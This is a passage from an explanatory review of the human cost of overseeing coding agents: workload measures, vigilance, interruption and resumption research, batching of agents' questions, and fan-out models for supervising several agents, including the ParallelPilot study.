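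Interaction counts can also differ from workload ratings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *MemoSync*, a system that shows developers what a coding agent has stored in its memory and lets them edit it. In an experiment with 132 people, those who used MemoSync took many more actions to monitor and control the agent's memory than those who used either of two simpler systems, but they performed better and did not report a higher workload. Judged by interaction counts alone, MemoSync would have seemed the most burdensome of the three. The extra actions may have replaced harder work, such as guessing why the agent had applied an old rule to a new project. But each participant used only one system, so differences in how people use the rating scales may have hidden a modest increase in workload.

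People can also misjudge time. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. According to Burelli and colleagues, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

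White and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, in which people expected AI to make tasks significantly faster but took just as long with it as without it. The researchers suggested that people misjudged the time because the work felt less effortful. If so, asking overseers how long they spent checking an agent's work is a poor substitute for timing them, especially if the agent makes the work feel easy.

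METR measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. Its follow-up, reported in early 2026, no longer found a clear slowdown, and the estimates leaned towards AI saving time. METR considered the new estimates unreliable because some developers would not take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped less with the tasks left in the trial. Studies of oversight may have the same problem if their comparison condition requires people to give up a tool they depend on.

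### Watching for something that rarely happens

Dissociation matters most for an overseer who seems to be doing nothing. During the Second World War, radar operators watched their screens for hours for a faint signal that might never appear. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, and the watcher had to press a key. In experiments published in 1948, people missed more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

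In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that people get worse at keeping watch because the job is demanding, rather than because it is so easy that they get bored and stop paying attention. In the experiments they reviewed, people gave these watches high NASA-TLX ratings and reported more stress afterwards. Blood flow in the brain also declined as detection got worse. A watcher has to keep deciding whether each event is the one that matters, and she can't rest because the next one might be. Both explanations could be true, since it takes effort to keep attending to something dull.

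An interaction count near zero can mean either very demanding oversight or none at all. Suppose a developer watches an agent move a live customer database to a new server. For 40 minutes she is ready to stop the agent at any moment, but she never needs to. The log for that period contains no typed words, approvals or interruptions. It would look the same if she had started the job and gone to lunch.

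Workload measures could help tell these cases apart. The developer who stayed would probably report high mental demand, and her responses to a vibrating probe might slow as the watch went on. But responding to the probe every few seconds might also keep her more alert. To test this, researchers could use the probe with only some overseers and compare how many planted faults each group caught.

The laboratory findings may not apply fully to people overseeing agents. Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to look at and could not take breaks when they wanted. Someone watching an agent sees text that changes and may be interesting, and most turns are short. The findings are more relevant to long, unattended runs on systems where a mistake can't be undone. In those runs, a decline in vigilance would add to the low-prevalence effect.

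### Measuring the work of verification

Questionnaires and sensors need willing participants, so neither can easily be applied to every session of a deployed product. Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to infer the burden of checking from programmers' behaviour in *When Help Hurts*, a paper for CHI 2026, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Their "verification-load" index, as described in a review on the website CHI 2026 map, combines five measures:

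- failures, such as code that does not run
- time until the code first compiles
- churn, meaning code that the programmer writes or accepts and then changes
- pauses
- switches between activities or windows

All five can come from activity records, but they capture more than a count of prompts or approvals does. In the invoicing example, the developer's long pauses over the six altered files would raise her score, although she typed only 15 words during that time.

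In the experiment, 60 people worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using it through suggestions within the code, a chat window, or a structured form for making requests. The same language model powered all three interfaces, so any differences between them came from the interface. The review reports that AI lowered rated workload, saved time and made the code more correct, though the advantages differed by interface.

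However, stress and fatigue rose over the series of tasks, and verification load partly accounted for the increase. It was a partial mediator, meaning that some of the relationship between working conditions and fatigue disappeared once the analysis controlled for it. People can find each task easier with AI, as the lower workload ratings suggest, and still get tired from repeated checking. A study that measures workload after a single task might therefore recommend an interface that wears people out over an afternoon.

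The review gives no sizes for these effects, so it isn't clear how large the fatigue problem was compared with the benefits. The mediation result is also limited because the researchers could assign people to interfaces but not to an amount of verification load. A programmer who was already tired might have paused more and made more mistakes, in which case fatigue would have caused some of the verification load.

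The index also shares some weaknesses of simpler counts. A pause doesn't show whether anyone was reading, and an overseer who accepts the first version unread will get a low score. Verification load may still be useful for comparing sessions in which people caught the same faults. The experiment used small tasks with known correct answers, mostly in one session, with a limited check the next day. Overseeing a long-running agent on a large codebase could involve much more reading and fewer compilations, so the five measures might need different weights.

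### Forecasting workload with simulated users

Kuo and colleagues propose estimating workload before any person tries a task. In their method, Synthetic TLX, an AI agent performs the task and then predicts the NASA-TLX ratings a human would give. They suggest that designers could use it to compare and improve versions of a website before testing them on people. Companies could also use it to find out how much work their AI agents create for users.

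To test the method, Kuo and colleagues recruited 162 people and assigned each one of three kinds of task: writing emails from attached information, shopping on a mock website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did a baseline version, a version in which the task itself was more complex, and a version that was badly presented. In the badly presented mystery, the chatbot restated every request, added a redundant summary and kept inviting the user to take the next step.

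Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the ratings under four sets of instructions. It did best when it adopted a human persona and carried out the task instead of only reading the materials. The table compares those predictions with people's ratings. Both are averages of the total across all six scales, which can range from 0 to 600.

| Task | Rated by | Baseline | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
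| Email | People | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| Email | AI agent | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Website | People | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
| Website | AI agent | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Chatbot | People | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| Chatbot | AI agent | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

The agent correctly predicted that both altered versions would be more demanding than the baseline in all three tasks, so the method could help catch design changes that add work. With the chatbot, the correlation between human and predicted scores reached 0.83, but Kuo and colleagues calculated it across all six scales as well as the different versions. An agent could achieve part of that correlation just by rating computer work as more demanding mentally than physically, which does not help anyone choose between two interfaces.

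The agent was less reliable when comparing the two altered versions. People found the badly presented website considerably more demanding than the more complex one, but the agent predicted the reverse. It did not mention that item names appeared only under the cursor, which may partly explain the error. The agent also reversed the order for email, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, though people's ratings differed only slightly there.

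The predictions for email and the chatbot were also far too low. Kuo and colleagues reduced the error by calibration, fitting a straight line that converts the agent's scores into human ones. They measured the improvement on the same data they had used to fit the line, so it may be smaller for new tasks. Calibration can't correct the reversal on the website, because a line that turns higher predictions into higher scores leaves the two versions in their predicted order.

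Averages also hide disagreement among people. Eleven of the 54 people who did the website task ranked the altered versions in the same order as the agent, and 16 of 54 did so for email. An overseer's expertise probably matters even more than a shopper's, because the same code can be routine to one developer and baffling to another. A simulated user would need to represent the particular people who will check the work.

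A more basic limitation of simulation for studies of oversight is that Synthetic TLX predicts people's questionnaire answers, so even a perfect forecast would miss any load that people don't notice or report. Kuo and colleagues also tested only short tasks, without long watches for rare faults or afternoons of repeated approvals. They present the method as a way to improve designs before a study with people, not as a replacement for one. Used this way, it could help researchers discard a confusing review screen early and spend their participants' time on measuring fatigue and missed faults.

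## Experiments on interruption and task switching

An overseer may need only ten seconds to answer an agent's question but still lose more than a minute, because she has to leave other work and then resume it. Psychologists have studied interrupted tasks since the 1920s, and since about 2000 they have directly measured how long people take to resume the earlier task.

### From the alert to the return

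*Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides an interruption into stages. First comes an alert, such as a ringing phone. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the switch to the interrupting task, when the person may briefly carry on with what she was doing. The resumption lag is the time between finishing the interrupting task and getting going again on the earlier one. The developer with the invoicing software went through these stages at minute 14. The agent's permission request was the alert, and her interruption lag was close to zero because she stopped mid-sentence. After approving the command, she had to look for her place in the report, which was part of her resumption lag.

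Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain why returning is slow with a model of how people remember goals. A goal here is an intention to do something, such as finish a particular sentence. Each goal has a level of activation, and the goal with the highest level directs what the person does. Trafton's team gives a simplified formula:

activation = ln(n ÷ √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time in seconds since she formed it. Suppose the developer decides to add a sales figure to her report and thinks of this goal six times in four seconds. Its activation is ln(6 ÷ 2), or about 1.1. She then spends 32 seconds on the agent's request without thinking of the goal, and its activation falls to ln(6 ÷ 6), which is 0. If she had reminded herself of the goal three times during those 32 seconds, its activation would have fallen only to ln(9 ÷ 6), or about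 0.4.

By then the command is fresher in her mind than the sales figure, so she needs a cue to recall the figure. The half-finished sentence on her screen may be enough, because seeing a cue adds activation to any goal linked to it. The formula fits behaviour only over a few tens of seconds, but it implies that resuming a task should take longer when the interruption lasts longer, leaves no chance to rehearse the goal or removes the cues.

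### Timing the return

In laboratory studies, researchers measure the time from when the earlier task reappears on the screen to the person's first click or key press. People also pause between actions when nothing interrupts them, so researchers subtract each person's usual pause to find the extra time taken to return to the task.

In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the screen switched to a task where they followed a moving aeroplane with the mouse. After an interruption, they took 1.55 seconds on average to make their first click, about 0.6 seconds longer than the 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted trials.

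In a second experiment, the interruptions lasted from 3 to 58 seconds. The fitted lag rises from about 1.2 seconds after the shortest interruptions to 1.8 seconds after the longest, and levels off once interruptions last roughly 15 to 25 seconds, much as the memory model predicts. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than a minute, which would include most code reviews. They also found longer lags after more demanding interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found the same with a planning puzzle in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*.

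A warning before an interruption can help people resume their task faster. Trafton and colleagues had 17 employees of a US Navy laboratory plan tank missions, and interrupted them ten times in each 20-minute session to have them classify aircraft for about 30 seconds. Eight of the employees got an eight-second warning before each interruption. They used it to prepare, for example by saying aloud what they would do when they came back, and in the first session they resumed about four seconds sooner than the others. By the third session the others had caught up. Even in the first session, the warning took longer than the time it saved, though the memory model suggests that a warning of one or two seconds would work as well.

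Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found that preparation helped people return to the interrupted task faster, and that altering the visual cues during the interruption made returning harder. A coding agent can easily alter these cues, for instance by changing a file the developer was reading.

These lags are short partly because the tasks were simple and the next step was often visible. The first click is also a crude measure of when someone resumes a task, since she may click before she remembers what she was doing. Getting back into a difficult paragraph or unfamiliar code probably takes much longer.

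### Interruptions in the office

Researchers have studied longer work by recording people at their own jobs. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. The employees received an average of about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. If someone switched to the email or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers assumed the alert was the cause.

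People spent nearly ten minutes on the message and whatever else they opened before returning to any of their earlier programs. On average, they took another 10 to 15 minutes to concentrate on the interrupted task again. In 27% of cases, they took more than two hours to resume it. People took significantly longer to return to a window if other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than if they covered less than a quarter, which fits the idea that people need cues.

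Not all of this time should be counted as lost, because the study had no comparison group without alerts, and people may have done useful work in the other programs or taken a break they needed anyway. The times also varied a lot. For the final stage of returning, the standard deviation was larger than the average for both email and instant messages, so a minority of very long gaps probably pulled the averages up.

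For *Understanding Email Interaction Increases Organizational Productivity*, Jackson, Dawson and Wilson (2003) recorded the screens of 16 employees of a British office-equipment company for more than 180 hours. They timed how long each person took to return to their previous pace of work after an email, and the average was 64 seconds. A researcher had to judge when this had happened, usually from when the employee stopped moving the cursor around and jumping between screens. They cite a recovery time of at least 15 minutes for software developers after a phone call, and suggest that creative work is harder to resume.

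### The 23-minute figure

Articles about distraction often claim that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption, which misreports a finding by Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* quotes one version of the claim, from Forbes, in which it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" on the original task.

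Mark's team followed 36 managers, analysts, software developers and other office workers for about three days each, timing their activities to the second and grouping them into "working spheres", or roughly projects. *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) reports that people resumed 82% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. Before going back to it, they worked in an average of 1.92 other spheres, a pattern Mark also described in an interview with Gallup.

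The figure is therefore the time people spent away from a project, most of it presumably on other work. If the developer spent 22 minutes on two other jobs and then found her place in the report in five seconds, her absence would still count as more than 20 minutes. The average also leaves out work that people did not resume that day. A 2005 press report quoted by Poynter (2005) described an earlier figure of 25 minutes as the time taken to return to the task, which is closer to what Mark measured.

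Much of the disagreement between published recovery times comes from where researchers start and stop the clock:

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | The earlier task reappears | First click | 1.5 seconds |
| Jackson and colleagues | The person has dealt with the email | She is working at her previous pace | 64 seconds |
| Iqbal and Horvitz | She returns to any of her earlier programs | She stays over 15 seconds in the interrupted one | 11 to 17 minutes |
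| Mark | She leaves the project | She resumes it | 23 minutes |

### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down on the task they interrupt. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them students in Germany, played a personnel manager with 12 emails to answer. Each person did this three times: without interruptions, with questions from a "supervisor" about personnel matters, and with questions about unrelated matters, such as the number of hot dogs needed for a party. The questions came about every two minutes by phone or instant message.

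| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People made about the same number of errors and were equally polite in each condition. Mark and colleagues suggest that interrupted people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. Working this way led to more stress, frustration and effort after only about 20 minutes. Measured by speed and errors alone, interruptions would have appeared to improve productivity.

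However, the times in the table exclude time spent on the interruptions. Interrupted people saved a little over two minutes on their emails. At one question every two minutes, they would have faced about ten, so answering them would have cancelled the saving if each took more than about 15 seconds. The emails were also easy, with the answers on a fact sheet, and people may not be able to speed up in the same way when checking unfamiliar code.

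Loughborough University's *The true cost of email interruptions* (2012) describes a small study at a car rental company in which a typical task took a third longer when people received simulated emails. The two results need not conflict, because the study also measured the time people spent handling the emails and recovering from them, and the total may include that time.

### Worse attention to the interrupting task

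Most research is about how an interruption affects the earlier task. In oversight, the effect on the interrupting task matters at least as much, because that task is to approve or reject the agent's proposed action. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work*, argues that people have to stop thinking about one task before they can give their full attention to another. She calls the attention that remains on the first task "attention residue".

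Jarrett (2009), in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*, describes two experiments. In the first, 84 undergraduates did a word puzzle and then assessed job applicants' CVs. Some had a puzzle they could finish and others had an impossible one, and half of each group worked under time pressure. Between the two tasks, they decided whether strings of letters were real words. Recognising words from the puzzle unusually quickly was a sign that they were still thinking about it.

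Students who had finished the puzzle under time pressure showed the least residue. In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, those who had finished under pressure also assessed the CVs better than the rest. Students who finished without time pressure did not get the same benefit, which Leroy attributes to a weaker sense of closure.

A deadline on the earlier task may have the opposite effect if the person has not finished. In *Tasks Interrupted*, Leroy and Glomb (2018) found that people who expected to return to their work under time pressure had more trouble concentrating on the interrupting task and performed worse on it. The developer who owes her manager a report is in this position when the agent asks permission to rebuild a database. She may approve a command she would have questioned an hour later, and the log would not link the mistake to the report.

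In *Task interrupted* (University of Washington, 2018), Leroy and Glomb also tested a remedy, in which people briefly note where they stopped and what they will do when they return. People who made this plan remembered more of the résumés they read during the interruption and made better decisions about them. The experiments did not test whether they also did better on the original task. Making a plan can take up to a minute, which is reasonable before a long review but not before every ten-second permission request.

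### Forty answers and two reviews

A simple formula shows why the number of interruptions can matter more than the number of words:

human time = answering time + number of interruptions × recovery time

Recovery time here means how long the overseer takes to return to her earlier work at her earlier pace. Jackson and colleagues measured recovery time this way and found an average of 64 seconds, so 60 seconds is a fair starting assumption, though their participants were not overseeing agents.

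Suppose one agent asks the developer 40 separate questions while she works on her report. She answers each with a single word in ten seconds and takes 60 seconds to recover, which adds up to 40 × 70 = 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. Another agent asks for two written reviews. She spends six minutes writing 150 words for each and again takes 60 seconds to recover, for a total of 14 minutes. The short answers take more than three times as long as the reviews, although word count makes the reviews look more than seven times as demanding (300 words against 40).

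The recovery time largely determines the result:

| Recovery per interruption | Forty separate answers | Forty answers in four batches | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 13.3 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 12.3 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 46.7 minutes | 10.7 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 126.7 minutes | 18.7 minutes | 18 minutes |

The separate answers and the reviews take equal time when the developer needs about eight seconds to recover. Ranking the two agents by word count gives the correct order if she recovers faster than that, perhaps because she is only watching the agent and has no other work to return to, and the wrong order if she recovers more slowly.

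With the 23-minute figure, the formula would put the time lost to forty interruptions at over 15 hours. That total is absurd because the formula would count the developer's other work as recovery, and count it again at every interruption.

The formula counts each interruption separately, so it also overstates the time lost when a question arrives before the developer has recovered from the last one. It leaves out stress and missed faults, so two schedules that take the same time could differ in how well the developer judges what she approves.

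### Batching and timing

Batching saves time because the developer recovers once per batch rather than once per answer. If each recovery takes 60 seconds, handling the 40 short answers in seven batches or fewer would take her less time than the two reviews.

Jackson and colleagues make the same case for email with a hypothetical example. If an employee takes 90 seconds to read and recover from each message, nine messages read separately take her 13.5 minutes. They estimate that she could read all nine together and recover in about six minutes. They advise people to check email no more than once every 45 minutes, which limits interruptions to 11 in an eight-hour day instead of a possible 96. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not from a test of whether people got more done.

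Agents' questions are harder to batch than email because one answer may determine the next question. An agent that has to wait 45 minutes for permission may also sit idle or guess. Asking is often worth the interruption. If a question takes up 70 seconds of the developer's time and a wrong guess would take her ten minutes to read and correct, asking saves time whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 12%. In the invoicing example, the agent could have spared her some of the later checking and correction by asking about refunds before it edited files.

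An agent can reduce both burdens by asking as many questions as possible before the overseer moves on to other work. Imai and colleagues recommended early questions for a different reason, and Zhou and colleagues tested a tree of closed questions that puts the whole interview first. Early questions can't cover problems that the agent discovers only as it works, and a person may not know what she wants until she sees a first version.

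When a question has to come later, its timing matters. Iqbal and Horvitz cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to resume their task, and felt worse, if they were interrupted when their mental workload was high. In their own study, employees who waited before answering an alert often completed a paragraph first, which the researchers saw as a way to make the work easier to resume.

Yet those who waited did not return to their work any faster. After email alerts, the final stage of returning took them 15 minutes and 50 seconds, not significantly less than the 16 minutes and 33 seconds it took people who had switched at once. People chose for themselves when to switch, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, so good timing could still help. But the result suggests that reaching a stopping point does not guarantee a quick return.

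An agent also can't easily detect when its overseer has reached a stopping point, and it may finish a step while the overseer is in the middle of a sentence. People who sit near each other can judge this better. Mark told Gallup that office workers listened for a natural break in a colleague's work before interrupting, and that people who sat near their collaborators were interrupted more but worked for longer stretches between switches. A tool could similarly hold routine questions until the overseer saves a document or looks at the agent's window, while still alerting them immediately to anything urgent.

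The office workers in Mark's study interrupted themselves about 44% of the time, so silencing alerts would not remove all task switching. A developer who gets no alerts from an agent may keep checking whether it has finished, and each check can disrupt her work as much as an alert would.

### How far the findings carry over to agents

The memory account should apply to an agent's questions as well as to a colleague's, since it depends on what happens to the earlier goal and not on who interrupts. The sizes of the effects are less certain. A permission request may delay people less than an email because it doesn't lead into an inbox full of other messages. The employees in Iqbal and Horvitz's study opened, wrote and sent more email during a diversion than before the alert, so some of their lost time came from using the email program.

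In other ways an agent's question may be more disruptive. To answer it well, the developer has to remember what she asked the agent to do and work out what it has done since, so she has to get back into the agent's task as well as her own. Programming a simulated video recorder or tracking an aeroplane required nothing comparable. She may also feel pressed to answer at once because the agent has stopped. Employees in the Microsoft study responded to 71% of instant messages within 15 seconds but to only 41% of emails, and some explained that the sender was waiting.

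It is also unclear whether a question is less disruptive if it concerns what the overseer is already working on. The office workers Mark followed described such interruptions as helpful. But in the experiment with the personnel manager's emails, related questions were about as stressful as unrelated ones and, as far as one can tell from the total times, took no less time to recover from. Those related questions shared only a topic with the emails and did not help anyone answer them. An agent's question about the function a developer is editing could be more useful, because it might reveal a mistake in her instructions.

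The clearest benefit of interruption is that people can correct mistakes early. Mark described 17 NASA engineers who designed a spacecraft in one room and cut design time from six months to nine hours, partly because they caught each other's mistakes immediately and avoided redoing work. Many other things changed when they moved into one room, so it's unclear how much the interruptions contributed. Trafton and colleagues add that interruptions can relieve boredom, which might help someone watching an agent for a long time. Constant permission requests are unlikely to help in this way, since the testers in Anthropic's study rarely stopped a dangerous command after 50 prompts.

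## Studies of one person supervising several agents

A question from one agent often interrupts a person's work with another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions going at once. Robotics researchers began asking in the early 2000s how many machines one person can look after, and their models are a useful starting point for software agents.

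### Neglect time and fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. The longer the user ignores the robot, the less effective it tends to become. Neglect time is how long she can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she then needs to get it working properly again, including finding out what is wrong.

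The share of her time that one robot takes up is

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it by dividing one by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose that a coding agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of its overseer's time. Each agent takes up four of every 24 minutes, so she can supervise six of them. This leaves her no time for anything else, and it works only if no two agents need her at the same time.

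A longer neglect time isn't always better. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that can reason independently for a long time if its user first describes the world in formal logic. Writing that description could take more time than the robot saves, and a coding agent that needs a very detailed specification might have the same drawback.

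### Robots in a maze

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The simplest robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and kept going, and the most capable planned a path around anything within range of its sensors. Each person had 18 robots, more than they could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at any time. Some of the students first paid to take part didn't try very hard, so the researchers switched to races between eight people, with cash prizes.

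| Robot | Fan-out with many obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Similar people using the same controls could run between one and nine robots, depending on the robot and the maze. A claim that people can supervise a certain number of agents therefore means little without a description of the agents and their tasks.

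Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interactions directly because most of the work was thinking and only a small part was giving commands. They instead calculated interaction time from fan-out and the time that robots stayed active. The result was about the same for all three robots, as it should be when the controls are identical. It rose by 25% to 46% when a lower-resolution display forced people to scroll, so it can also help designers compare interfaces.

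Neglect time was harder to measure. Olsen and Wood first timed how long each robot could run by itself from a random starting point, but this consistently overestimated how long people left it alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter journeys because they didn't trust it. The researchers therefore used activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) instead separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its user thinks it can. In that study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out.

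Interaction time may also grow with the number of robots, because the person has more robots to monitor and more situations to remember. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of getting back into each robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. This effort is similar to the resumption lag, except that the situation has usually changed while the person was away.

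### Agents that wait for attention

A machine that needs help doesn't always get it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the model. A drone may be in a queue while its operator deals with another one, or the operator may not have noticed that it needs her. Their formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

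If each of the coding agents in the example spends two minutes in a queue and another two minutes unnoticed, fan-out falls from 6 to 20 ÷ (4 + 2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5. Interaction time already includes the time the overseer needs to regain an understanding of an agent's situation. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this time separately, but they couldn't tell from cursor movements when someone had regained that understanding.

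This formula gives only a rough limit. While one agent is in the queue, the overseer is busy with another, so the delay takes no extra time from her. Cummings and Mitchell include the delay because a machine performs badly while it waits. Queues also get longer as agents are added, so waits measured with four agents may not apply to someone supervising two or eight.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the model with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that attacked air defences. The drones followed their planned routes without help, but people had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Dealing with a drone's problem took 81.5 seconds on average. Problems waited in the queue for an average of 35.0 seconds, while those that people failed to notice waited an average of 263.7 seconds. They counted a problem as unnoticed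 only when the person was not doing anything else, so overload in that moment can't explain the delay. Research on vigilance has also found that people can watch poorly when they have nothing else to do.

Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped people manage the schedule. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones and struggled to control all four. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

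Performance also suffers before a person runs out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. For instance, US Navy personnel controlling simulated missiles did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation when they had 16 missiles to manage. If the same threshold applied to the overseer with six coding agents, she should have only four. Four would keep her busy 67% of the time and five 83%, even without any waiting.

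### Which question to answer first

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how several agents should share one person's attention. In their example, two coding agents stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

In one mathematical model, an agent can ask the person, search existing records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty, and the aim is to minimise the total.

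Searching becomes less worthwhile each time it fails, and at some point asking takes less effort than continuing to search. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

Wang and colleagues proved that no method of scoring each agent separately always gives the best order for answering agents' questions, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. They proposed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. They also found that an agent with other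 work to do may do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. Asking sooner saves the agent time but can increase the demand on the person.

The researchers chose the model's cost for each interruption rather than measuring it, and they assumed that the person's answers are always correct. Their tests used simulations and AI agents, without human overseers, so the results show how to schedule questions once the human costs are known.

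### Developers with several coding agents

In research on coding agents, both Long and colleagues and *The Work Behind Delegation* draw on Thomas Sheridan's older theory of supervisory control, which covers planning a machine's work, instructing it, monitoring it and intervening.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, who mostly started extra agents to fill time they would otherwise have spent waiting. The developers estimated that 45% of their coding now involved several sessions at once. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the developers missed them most consistently, and some returned to a session to find it had been stuck for a while. One developer could no longer remember what they had told an agent in another window. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 58% of developers rated tracking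 changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding.

ParallelPilot is designed to reduce this effort. It suggests how to divide the work, warns when two tasks would change the same file, keeps a summary of each session, and shows all the agents on a dashboard that flags those needing attention. In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested it with 16 developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes for six coding tasks with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for six tasks in a different project without it. The order varied, and developers could run several agents in both conditions.

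After each session, the developers rated statements about their experience from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements below are shortened.

| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking every agent took a lot of mental effort | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching between agents disrupted my focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
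| I was constantly switching instead of making progress | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| I noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| I felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| My interventions redirected the agent successfully | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, but the others were. Developers with ParallelPilot ran about one more agent at their peak and still reported less effort and disruption. The tool seems to have helped them notice when an agent needed help. Failing to notice that a drone needed help caused the longest waits in the drone experiment. In the earlier example, removing the two minutes of unnoticed waiting would raise fan-out from 3.5 to 4.3.

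The study does not show that people could oversee more agents well. The developers did not have to review or merge any code, and Long and colleagues did not measure how accurately the developers checked it. The researchers confirmed that each completed task had a corresponding change in the code, a much lower standard than confirming that the change was right. Nine developers saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four said ParallelPilot made it easier, and three said it was easier without ParallelPilot.

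Some developers thought the dashboard weakened their grasp of the work. Without it, they had refreshed their memory of each task whenever they checked on an agent. One said that with the dashboard they ended up "not thinking as hard", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. A lower score for mental effort could therefore reflect less bookkeeping, less checking or both.

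The size of the benefit is uncertain for other reasons too. The participants all knew which setup was the new tool and worked for the company that had developed it, which may have made their ratings more favourable. But most of those who started with ParallelPilot applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would have narrowed the measured difference between the setups. Because the tool both planned and displayed the work, the study can't separate the effects of the two. Developers whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in speed (a correlation of 0.62). Improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient, but not clearly with the amount of work completed.

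Twenty minutes is also too short to show what happens when someone returns to a session after hours away. Long and colleagues cite *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (2026), which reports that users could not manage the amount of information produced by three research agents running at once in a six-week deployment.

### Where coding agents differ from robots

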